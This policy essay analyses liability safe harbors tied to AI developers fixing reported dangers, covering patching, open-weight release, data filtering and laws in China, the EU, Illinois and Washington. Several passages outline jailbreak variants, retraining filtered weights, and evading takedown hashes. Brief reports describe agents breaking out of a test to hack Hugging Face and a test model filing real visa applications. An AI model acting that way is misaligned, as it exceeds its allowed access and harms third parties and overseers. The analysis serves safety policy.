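If a patch blocks the technique described in a notice, that is little evidence that it will block other techniques for the same task. A developer in a hurry could train its filter on the reported prompt and a few paraphrases, pass a test built from them, and still leave the capability open to anyone who phrases the request as a riddle. Platforms face a similar "stay-down" problem when users repost removed material, but this version is harder because a disguised request for a weapon may share no words with the original complaint.

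The history of Anthropic's filters suggests that broad rules help. The classifier that reads whole exchanges did not need a list of code words, because a strange answer about food flavorings looks suspicious when read with the prompt that produced it. A developer's closest equivalent to a stay-down system is to train on a whole category of danger instead of the examples in one complaint. Because this training is broader, it also blocks more legitimate requests.

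A model makes more mistakes when it must disguise its answers in code, which matters a great deal to an amateur who cannot check a recipe. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguise on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science exam. The model's score fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one method and 32.3 percent with the other. The gap between the two methods suggests, however, that a persistent attacker could find one that lowers accuracy less.

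Tests of a patch should therefore include requests that are split into pieces, translated, disguised as fiction or spread over several conversations. If someone later gets through with a new variant, the law has to treat it either as a failure of the old patch or as a new problem with its own deadline. The safe harbor would be nearly worthless to developers if every variant counted as a failure, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But a developer that got a new deadline for every variant could patch one prompt at a time and keep its immunity throughout.

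A workable rule might depend on whether the testing body had already listed the new variant's type. If it had, the developer should have caught the variant and would lose its protection. If the type was new, the developer would get a new deadline, and the testing body would add the type to the list for every developer.

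## Weights that have already been released

A developer cannot patch a copy of its model that sits on somebody else's computer. A carmaker recalling cars with faulty brakes can usually find the owners, who want the repair, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who has copies, and some of those people want the harmful capability. The developer can only publish corrected weights as a new version alongside the old one. Filters don't solve the problem because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

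### Old copies and their descendants

The old version also remains in models built from it, and correcting the original does not change them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by training another model's weights further, compressing them or merging them with a third model's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who build on open weights inherit their flaws.

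People quickly make variants of popular models. Black Forest Labs released the image generator Flux in August 2024, and less than a year later Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 variants of it, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The paper also cites a count of more than 100,000 variants of Stable Diffusion, an older family of image generators, on the model-sharing site Civitai.

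*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Later generations tend to have more permissive licenses, and their documentation is shorter and relies more on templates. A developer therefore can't count on a safety warning or a license term that requires updates to reach the people who use its model's descendants.

In principle, the developer could publish the repair as a list of changes that owners of descendant models could add to their weights. Someone would still have to apply and test the changes on each model, and compressing the weights afterwards could erase the repair.

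### How often users change models

Nobody seems to have measured how many users install a corrected version of an open-weight model for safety reasons. The closest evidence is *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026), which examined 323 open-source software projects that use downloadable models. Projects changed their models between consecutive releases in 406 of 2,814 cases, or about 14 percent, and changed ordinary software libraries three times as often. Most of the model changes were additions, so projects tended to accumulate old models as they grew.

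The rate at which projects replaced one model with another must be lower than 14 percent, since that figure includes additions. But the method probably misses cases in which a developer replaces a file without changing its name. A program that downloads the model afresh each time would then get the repair automatically. These are also public projects run by people with no wish to keep a dangerous model, so their behavior is weak evidence of how attackers would act.

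Even a conscientious user may struggle to find the right version. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 57 percent of major releases and 65 percent of minor ones were missing from the owner's pages. Old versions also stay popular. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, although newer versions existed.

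All this makes the water plant bargain hard to apply to open weights. Suppose the university group had found the capability in an open-weight model. The developer could publish corrected weights on March 20, and criminals could still attack a plant in May with the version they had downloaded in January. Shielding the developer from claims over the May attack would reward a repair that had done nothing to prevent it. But a developer who remained liable for every old copy would have little reason to make the repair, because doing so would hardly reduce that liability.

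A corrected version does more good when the fault harms the user, because someone whose chatbot encourages self-harm or whose coding assistant writes insecure programs has a reason to install it.

### Model-sharing sites

Like YouTube, sites that distribute open weights host other people's files, so the rules for hosts fit them at least in outline. On November 23, 2026, Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models, 441,895 of which generate text, according to *Spanner* (2026).

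The difficulty is deciding which files to delete. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, studied incidents at Hugging Face, Civitai and the software site GitHub, and call these sites one of the hardest problems in platform governance so far, because an AI system can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. A reviewer can see whether a video is a pirated film, but can't tell from the file whether a model that generates pictures of a real person will be used by a satirist or a blackmailer.

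It is also unclear whether such a model is illegal. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images, not the software that makes them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar gap in Britain, where the Online Safety Act banned sharing sexual deepfakes but not creating them, though the government had said it would criminalize that too. A host that loses protection only when it knows of illegal material risks little by ignoring a notice about a lawful tool. A takedown law for dangerous capabilities would first have to specify which models are illegal to distribute.

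In the meantime, sites rely on their own rules, which they apply unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that the company removed models that imitated the voice of China's president but left up models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's. In one case, a Hugging Face co-founder justified the removal by citing a ban on political uses in the terms of some underlying software. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the nonprofit AI Forensics more recently found that the site hosts tools that can make sexual deepfakes.

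### What happened after Civitai's ban

The best-documented mass removal of models happened at Civitai. The site already prohibited sexually explicit images of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable individuals, nearly all of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models the researchers examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

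In May 2025, Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws and pressure from its payment processors. Complaints about individual models had evidently not been enough. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to a count by two researchers at the University of Zurich.

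Many of the models were soon back online. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before deleting the models, and users organized on the chat service Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where they had names such as "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists had built a separate website where users could look up a deleted model and follow a link to its copy.

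The 5,000 reappearances, compared with 50,000 deletions, suggest that the ban removed most of the models from easy public view. But the count covers only the copies that 404 Media could trace on one site, and nobody knows how many people kept private copies. The ban also did not stop people from making replacements, because Stable Diffusion and Flux remain available. Someone with about 20 photographs, a powerful home computer and 15 minutes can train a new model of a person from either one.

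Even so, the ban probably helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal by hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, and casual users are a large part of the deepfake problem. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if he has to find a hidden archive or train a model himself. Removal would do much less to stop a nerve agent attack, because one determined person with one copy is enough.

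The grace period was a mistake that a capability law could easily repeat. If a developer announced that it would withdraw an open-weight model in thirty days because of a confirmed danger, anyone who wanted the dangerous capability would know which model to download. The site should block downloads before hearing objections, and the notice should stay confidential until downloads are blocked.

Hugging Face could also have caught many of the returning files. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and the archivists' website lets people search by the same hashes. A site could refuse any upload whose hash matches that of a deleted file, much as the Take It Down Act requires for identical images. This would stop exact copies, but anyone could change a single weight and get a new hash.

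To catch altered copies, a site would have to compare the weights themselves. Researchers are developing ways to do this, and *Spanner* proposes one that measures how closely two language models are related even if their designs differ. Casper and colleagues say that mapping the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Enforcing a takedown list would be far easier, since the site would only have to compare each new upload with the models on the list. But most existing methods don't work on merged models or on new models trained to imitate a banned one, and an uploader could deliberately disguise a model's origin.

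### Filtering the training data

A developer can do little after releasing the weights, so most of the useful work has to happen before release. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A program searched the training data and kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored roughly half. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

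The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge. On questions about biological threats, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could see all four options, though some of that improvement may come from guessing, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test.

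O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with defenses added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those added defenses, called circuit breaking, but had no effect on the filtered models.

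The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two specialized chips, which is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the text would be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP test and its training documents cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they cover relatively harmless knowledge. The argument is plausible for biology, but the 10,000 figure probably overstates how much retraining is needed, since Rosati and colleagues restored a filtered model's score far sooner with harsher retraining.

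Like an unlearned model, a filtered one can still use dangerous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. That reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, since an amateur may need help understanding the passage.

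These were small models with modest abilities, and it is uncertain how well the results carry over to leading models. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in an experiment on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They think filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or tendencies such as writing abusive text.

Filtering is also useless as a response to a notice, because it requires a new training run. A legislature could make filtering a condition of the safe harbor for open-weight models, but protection would then depend on what the developer did before anyone complained, which is not notice and takedown in the ordinary sense.

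### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

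Moonshot removed about a sixth of the new model's improvement over its predecessor and released the rest. The model gained 48 points, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. By another measure the effect was substantial, because the model failed 19 percent of the tasks, twice the 9.5 percent it would have failed otherwise.

General programming skill probably explains much of what was left. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find its mistakes and write working programs can do a good deal of hacking without having studied attacks. O'Brien and colleagues had an easier target, since knowledge about dangerous viruses comes from a fairly small set of documents. Casper and colleagues listed the overlap between attack and defense in computer security as an open problem for filtering, and Moonshot's result suggests the problem is serious.

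Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material, and code for attacking computers is much easier to find than instructions for making a pathogen. The 81 percent figure is therefore best read as a minimum for what a skilled user could get from the model.

This is another reason to prefer capping what the released model can do rather than requiring reasonable efforts. Moonshot would have satisfied a rule that required only a real effort to reduce the danger, even though it had published a far better hacking model than its last one.

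### Staged release and resistance to tampering

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, since it can't undo that step. In a staged release, it first offers the model on its own servers or to a limited group, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. During the hosted stage, notice and takedown works as well as it does for any other hosted model. If a confirmed notice arrives, the developer can repair the model before releasing the weights, or withhold them.

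Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. Twelve days is short but could be enough to catch some problems, given that Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 within three days of its launch. A dangerous capability that takes a university group months to find would not be caught before the weights were published. The developer also learns little from a hosted stage about what people could achieve by altering the weights, unless it lets some of them retrain the model on its servers.

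More technical forms of partial release are less promising. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and distribute the rest, but this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. The developer could also distribute encrypted weights that work only with its cooperation. But Casper and colleagues say that current techniques can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in today's leading models.

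Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes, would be the most direct protection, but it remains unreliable because retraining has overcome most such defenses. It could still supplement filtering. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted a wider range of attacks than models with only one.

Developers report taking few of these steps. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organization. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing whether people could retrain its model for harm. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may do more than they report, but under a safe harbor that required these steps,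 most would have to do something new, or at least provide evidence of what they already do.

### How much time is left

Proud and Fram write that open-weight models have not yet reached the level where removing capabilities from the weights is critical. They see this as a reason to develop better methods now, so they are ready when needed. Their main concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they may well be right about those.

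There is less time in computer security. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in mid-October. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model that can hack as well as the one behind Fable 5, which came out in June, will appear around the end of 2026 or the start of 2027. Nobody will be able to withdraw it while the developer improves a filter.

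The overall gap may be narrower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. That figure comes from general benchmarks, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's.

Attackers already use open models. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

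This evidence partly fits Proud and Fram's view, since the attacks did not depend on abilities new to defenders. But many cheap, ordinary attacks can do a lot of damage, especially to organizations that don't follow good practice. The resold access also shows that hosting a model does not keep it from criminals, although the developer can close the accounts it discovers.

When a notice about a leading hosted model is confirmed, open-weight models may have the same capability about half a year later. If testing bodies passed such notices to every developer that plans to publish weights, those developers could use the delay to test for the capability before release, while they can still act on the result.

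### The case for open release

The features that make a release irreversible also make it useful to people with good intentions. Researchers can test an open-weight model without an account and examine its weights as well as its answers. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best then available. Proud and Fram showed how easily an unlearned skill returns, which they could not have done using only hosted models that they were not allowed to alter.

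A downloaded copy of a model doesn't change, which also makes research on it repeatable. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that companies update hosted models and eventually retire them, after which nobody can replicate earlier studies of them. Takedown relies on this same control over hosted models. If a developer fixes a hosted model after a notice and deletes the old version, outsiders can no longer check whether the complaint was justified or whether the fix was an improvement. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to keep the old version available to accredited testers.

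Open weights also let users fix models themselves. A hospital that finds a dangerous error in a medical model can retrain its copy the same week and share the result with other hospitals, even if the developer disagrees or has gone out of business. It can also keep a working version if the developer's next one is worse, whereas everyone who relied on Fable 5 lost it at once.

The added danger from open release is still uncertain. Casper and colleagues think that publishing the weights of some models could enable serious misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping other models closed could hold back science or concentrate power in a few companies. This is a reason to attach special duties only to models that exceed a stated level of dangerous capability, and to leave alone the great majority of the 3.3 million models on Hugging Face.

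## Laws and bills that tie developer liability to later fixes

No country has enacted a law that exempts developers from liability for earlier harm if they repair a model after receiving a notice. China requires the repair but doesn't grant immunity to developers who make it. A bill in Illinois offered immunity without requiring repairs. European law comes closer to tying liability to repairs, because a company that could have supplied a safety update and didn't may have to compensate people injured as a result.

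### China's duty to correct the model

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it. The provider must then correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. If the provider finds a customer using the service to break the law, it must warn the customer, limit the service or cut it off.

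The internet regulator's April 2023 draft was stricter. It covered content that users reported or the provider found, and it gave the provider three months to prevent the model from generating that content again. This was a stay-down duty, which providers would meet mainly through further training. The final version replaced the three months with "promptly" and dropped the words about preventing a recurrence. It mentions training only as an example, so a provider could probably argue that a good filter is enough. Neither version included a test of whether the correction worked, so the regulator has no set standard for rejecting an ineffective one.

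Article 14 is also poorly suited to dangerous capabilities because its duty to correct is triggered by illegal content, which in China ranges from incitement to subvert state power to obscenity. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count, but so does a good deal of political speech, and the duty is the same for both. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API, so a company that only publishes weights seems to fall outside them.

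A provider that complies gets no immunity. Article 9 makes it responsible as the producer of what its model generates, much as the Munich court treated Google. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. In 2024, a district regulator in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing site that had generated prohibited material and suspended the site's writing function for 15 days. Such a suspension temporarily stops the output but does not show whether anyone changed the model.

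### Missing updates in European product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defense if the defect comes from a lack of software updates needed to maintain safety and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply an update, which a developer that hosts its model can do. Such a developer therefore can't defend against a claim by arguing that the model was safe by the standards at launch.

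The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates or set a deadline for them, but it can make a manufacturer liable if the lack of an update leads to injury. Under Article 7, a court cannot find a product defective merely because the manufacturer later released a better version or an update. This helps a developer deciding whether to act on a notice, because a patch alone can't prove that the earlier model was defective.

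But a person injured by a defective model before it was fixed can recover damages, even if the developer fixed it the day after learning of the defect. The developer could avoid liability only by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the model was under the developer's control. That defense doesn't depend on what the developer itself knew, so a notice matters less than it does under section 512.

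A victim of a weapons attack would still have a difficult case. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behavior of a child or a distracted machine operator. Making a nerve agent is hard to fit into that category. But if a court found a defect, the criminal's part in the harm would not reduce the developer's liability.

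The directive also covers fewer losses than the hypothetical bargain would. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data. The company that owns the water plant could not claim, though a resident who drank contaminated water might.

The directive's rules for open weights are favorable to developers. According to its preamble, a missing safety update is outside the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it and the product's owner did not install it. A developer that published corrected weights would therefore not be liable for the lack of an update in old copies, although it could still be liable if the original weights were defective when released. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would probably cover a university's model but might not cover one that a large company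 gives away to attract customers.

### The Commission's power to order a repair

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay.

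Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which is similar to a notice, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, and can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The panel filters complaints much as an accredited tester would under the regime described earlier, and the Commission's evaluation replaces a trial of the sender's evidence.

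If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act sets no fixed number of days, so the deadline depends on the case. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

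Before demanding measures, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is the closest European law comes to protecting a developer in exchange for a fix. But the Commission can choose not to accept the offer, and accepting it limits only the Commission's own action, so a person already injured with the model's help could still sue.

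The procedure should work well enough for a hosted model, because its developer can withdraw it if ordered to. Recalling open weights would remove the official download, but people could keep using the copies they already have.

It is also uncertain how much the Commission would learn about a repair. After its agents broke out during a test and hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI told EU authorities about the incident. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that European rules don't require an independent investigation of such incidents. Unless the Commission used its own powers to investigate, it would have to rely largely on the developer's account of what went wrong and how the developer responded.

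### A shield in exchange for publication

Senator Bill Cunningham filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Senate Bill 3444) in February 2026. The bill would instead have protected developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms". It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, or cost more than $100 million in computing.

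A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an act by the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under these thresholds, a developer would have faced ordinary liability for a nerve agent attack that killed or seriously injured 99 people and did less than $1 billion in damage, but could have qualified for the shield if there were one more victim. A legislature that wanted to protect companies from bankrupting claims would usually cap damages or require insurance. SB 3444 would instead have removed the liability entirely, leaving victims of the worst disasters with less legal recourse than victims of smaller ones.

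The shield also would not have covered the water plant example unless the attackers used a chemical or similar weapon. Criminals who follow a model's advice provide the human intervention themselves, so their attack falls outside the second category no matter how many people it hurts.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol on its website, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests on release. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, risk thresholds and computer security, and the developer could redact trade secrets. The developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for such models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, provided it had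 produced a similar protocol.

The bill did not require any repair. A developer that hosted its model had to describe how it would monitor for critical harm and respond, but protection depended on following the protocol "prior to the release". A developer could apparently publish a good plan for responding to dangerous discoveries, ignore it after launch and still meet the publication condition.

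A notice might have mattered indirectly, because the shield excluded harm that the developer caused intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and a company that received convincing evidence of a weapons capability and did nothing would have trouble denying that it had done so. But a company that made a careless, inadequate repair might be only negligent, and the bill protected negligent developers. A takedown shield, by contrast, would protect a developer that failed to notice a problem before release, but not if its later repair was late or failed.

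OpenAI supported the bill, and in April 2026 told *Wired* that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Two law professors whom Munis interviewed agreed with Anthropic. Anat Lior said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set a very low standard for developers. Gabriel Weil, who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, said it was "pretty indefensible" to exchange near-total protection for a weak requirement.

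OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbor, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward common national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement. Her account understates OpenAI's earlier support, since the safe harbor was the bill's main provision and OpenAI had publicly supported the bill's approach.

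The Illinois Senate extended the committee's deadline for *SB3444* three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The Senate had not held a floor vote on the bill.

In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower bill in Congress. According to PYMNTS, it would protect developers only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products, and only if the developers publish a model card and key design specifications. Publication would not help people downwind of a chemical attack, but it makes more sense as a condition for professional use, because a doctor who reads about a model's weaknesses can refuse to rely on it, and the patient can still hold the doctor responsible.

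### What Illinois enacted instead

Both companies endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, before the legislature passed it in May. Zimmermann (2026) reported in early July, in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, that Governor JB Pritzker had signed it into law. The law contains no shield like the one in SB 3444.

Illinois's new law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and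 audit requirements* explains. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and it requires annual outside audits from 2028.

The attorney general can enforce the law, but injured people cannot sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. They have to rely on any claims they have under ordinary law. The 72-hour deadline is for reporting, so a developer could meet it while the dangerous capability is still available to every user.

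A duty to report incidents can also miss important cases. Illinois modeled its law partly on California's, and GovAI notes that California officials said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A university's discovery that a model could help with an attack is even less likely to qualify because nothing has happened yet, although notice and takedown would be most valuable at that stage.

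### Conflicting signals from Washington

Congress has not settled whether developers are liable in the first place. Two proposals from autumn 2026 would make them more so.

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm caused by AI agents, which are systems that act on their own, for instance by running programs or sending messages. The draft's focus on agents suits a case like the Hugging Face breach better than one in which a criminal reads a model's advice and carries out the attack himself. Law360 reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day.

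The other proposal came from Senate negotiators, including the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Relying on a Reuters report, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that nobody had published the bill's text by September 14.

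The wording of such a duty could decide how much a notice matters. If the duty applied mainly to risks the developer knew about, a confirmed notice would oblige it to act, and a safe harbor could define what action was enough. If the duty covered every risk the developer should have foreseen, the inquiry would mostly concern what it did before release. The negotiators also want to override state AI laws, which could affect Illinois's new reporting duties before they have been used much.

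The Treasury has opposed any liability exemption for AI labs. On September 15, Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the refusal on CNBC the following week, saying that the companies wanted to warn of a 10 percent chance of extinction and have the government relieve them of liability for it, and "we will not do that". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, also quotes him as saying that the labs can slow down whenever they want.

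Bessent was objecting to a general waiver, which would require nothing of developers in return. He might accept a safe harbor with a strict repair condition. But the administration's argument depends on existing law being strong enough to discipline developers, which is doubtful. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), legal experts say that few precedents settle who pays when an agent causes damage or how careful a developer has to be.

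President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has tried more directly to make companies fix problems. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The task force responded on October 9 that companies must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm, and that it would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action", but it specified no penalty. Soon afterwards it put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

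At a White House task force meeting on November 12, officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The officials thought older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information. This account relies on one anonymous official. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), citing Reuters, describes an effort at the same meeting to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks against them. The officials may have discussed both.

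If the first account is right, the administration has moved toward a limited safe harbor for developers. Like the other American measures, it would reward disclosure rather than successful repair. It would also protect developers only from federal regulators, so the owner of a damaged water plant could still sue.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty or condition | Deadline | Effect on liability | Status in December 2026 |
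|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Article 14 | Provider discovers illegal content | Stop and remove it; correct the model, for instance by training; report | "Promptly" | No immunity; warning, correction order or suspension | In force since August 2023 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect injures someone, including for lack of a safety update | No duty to update | None | Strict liability; no immunity for a prompt repair | Applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026 |
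| EU AI Act, Commission powers | Breach of the rules, or serious concern after an evaluation | Reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Set case by case | Fines; private claims unaffected | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Release of a very large model | Publish a safety protocol and test report | By release | Immunity for critical harms unless intentional or reckless | Not enacted; returned to committee in May 2026 |
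| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident, for the reporting duty | Report it; also publish a framework and undergo audits | 72 hours to report | State enforcement; no private lawsuits under the law | Enacted; mostly effective January 2027 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm by an AI agent | No repair duty reported | None reported | Would make it easier to sue developers | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Senate draft | Development of the most advanced models | Design to prevent catastrophic risks | None reported | Duty of care; government could block release | Under negotiation in September 2026; no text published by then |

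### Separate duties along the supply chain

*From safe harbours to AI harbours*, by the law scholars Yang Lin and Taorui Guan, offers a more complete design than any of these bills. It proposes extending section 512 with an "AI harbour" for copyright, whose conditions for immunity depend on a company's role.

Data suppliers would have to disclose where their material came from. Developers would have to select their training data carefully, limit how much of it their models memorize, and add hidden watermarks that identify generated material. Deployers, the companies that offer a model to users, would have to run filters, handle complaints and deal with repeat infringers. A new AI Division of the US Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and approve technical standards.

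This division of labor fits much of the technical evidence. Careful data selection is most useful before training, while developers can update a filter after each complaint. If developers first had to meet the conditions that apply to them, one that built a model carelessly could not earn immunity just by responding quickly to notices. An agency that updates technical standards could also require stronger repairs as attacks improve, without waiting for a new statute.

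Complaints about dangerous capabilities would go to the deployer, which often can't change the weights. A small company that builds a chemistry tutor on somebody else's model can block certain questions in its own product, but the capability would remain in every other product that uses the model. A law based on this design would need to make deployers forward serious complaints to the developer and give the developer a deadline as well.

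Open weights make the roles harder to assign. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is both its deployer and its only user, and a criminal in that position will not handle complaints. The developer would have met its duties before release, and without a responsible deployer, no one would be left to make the repair under the AI harbour.

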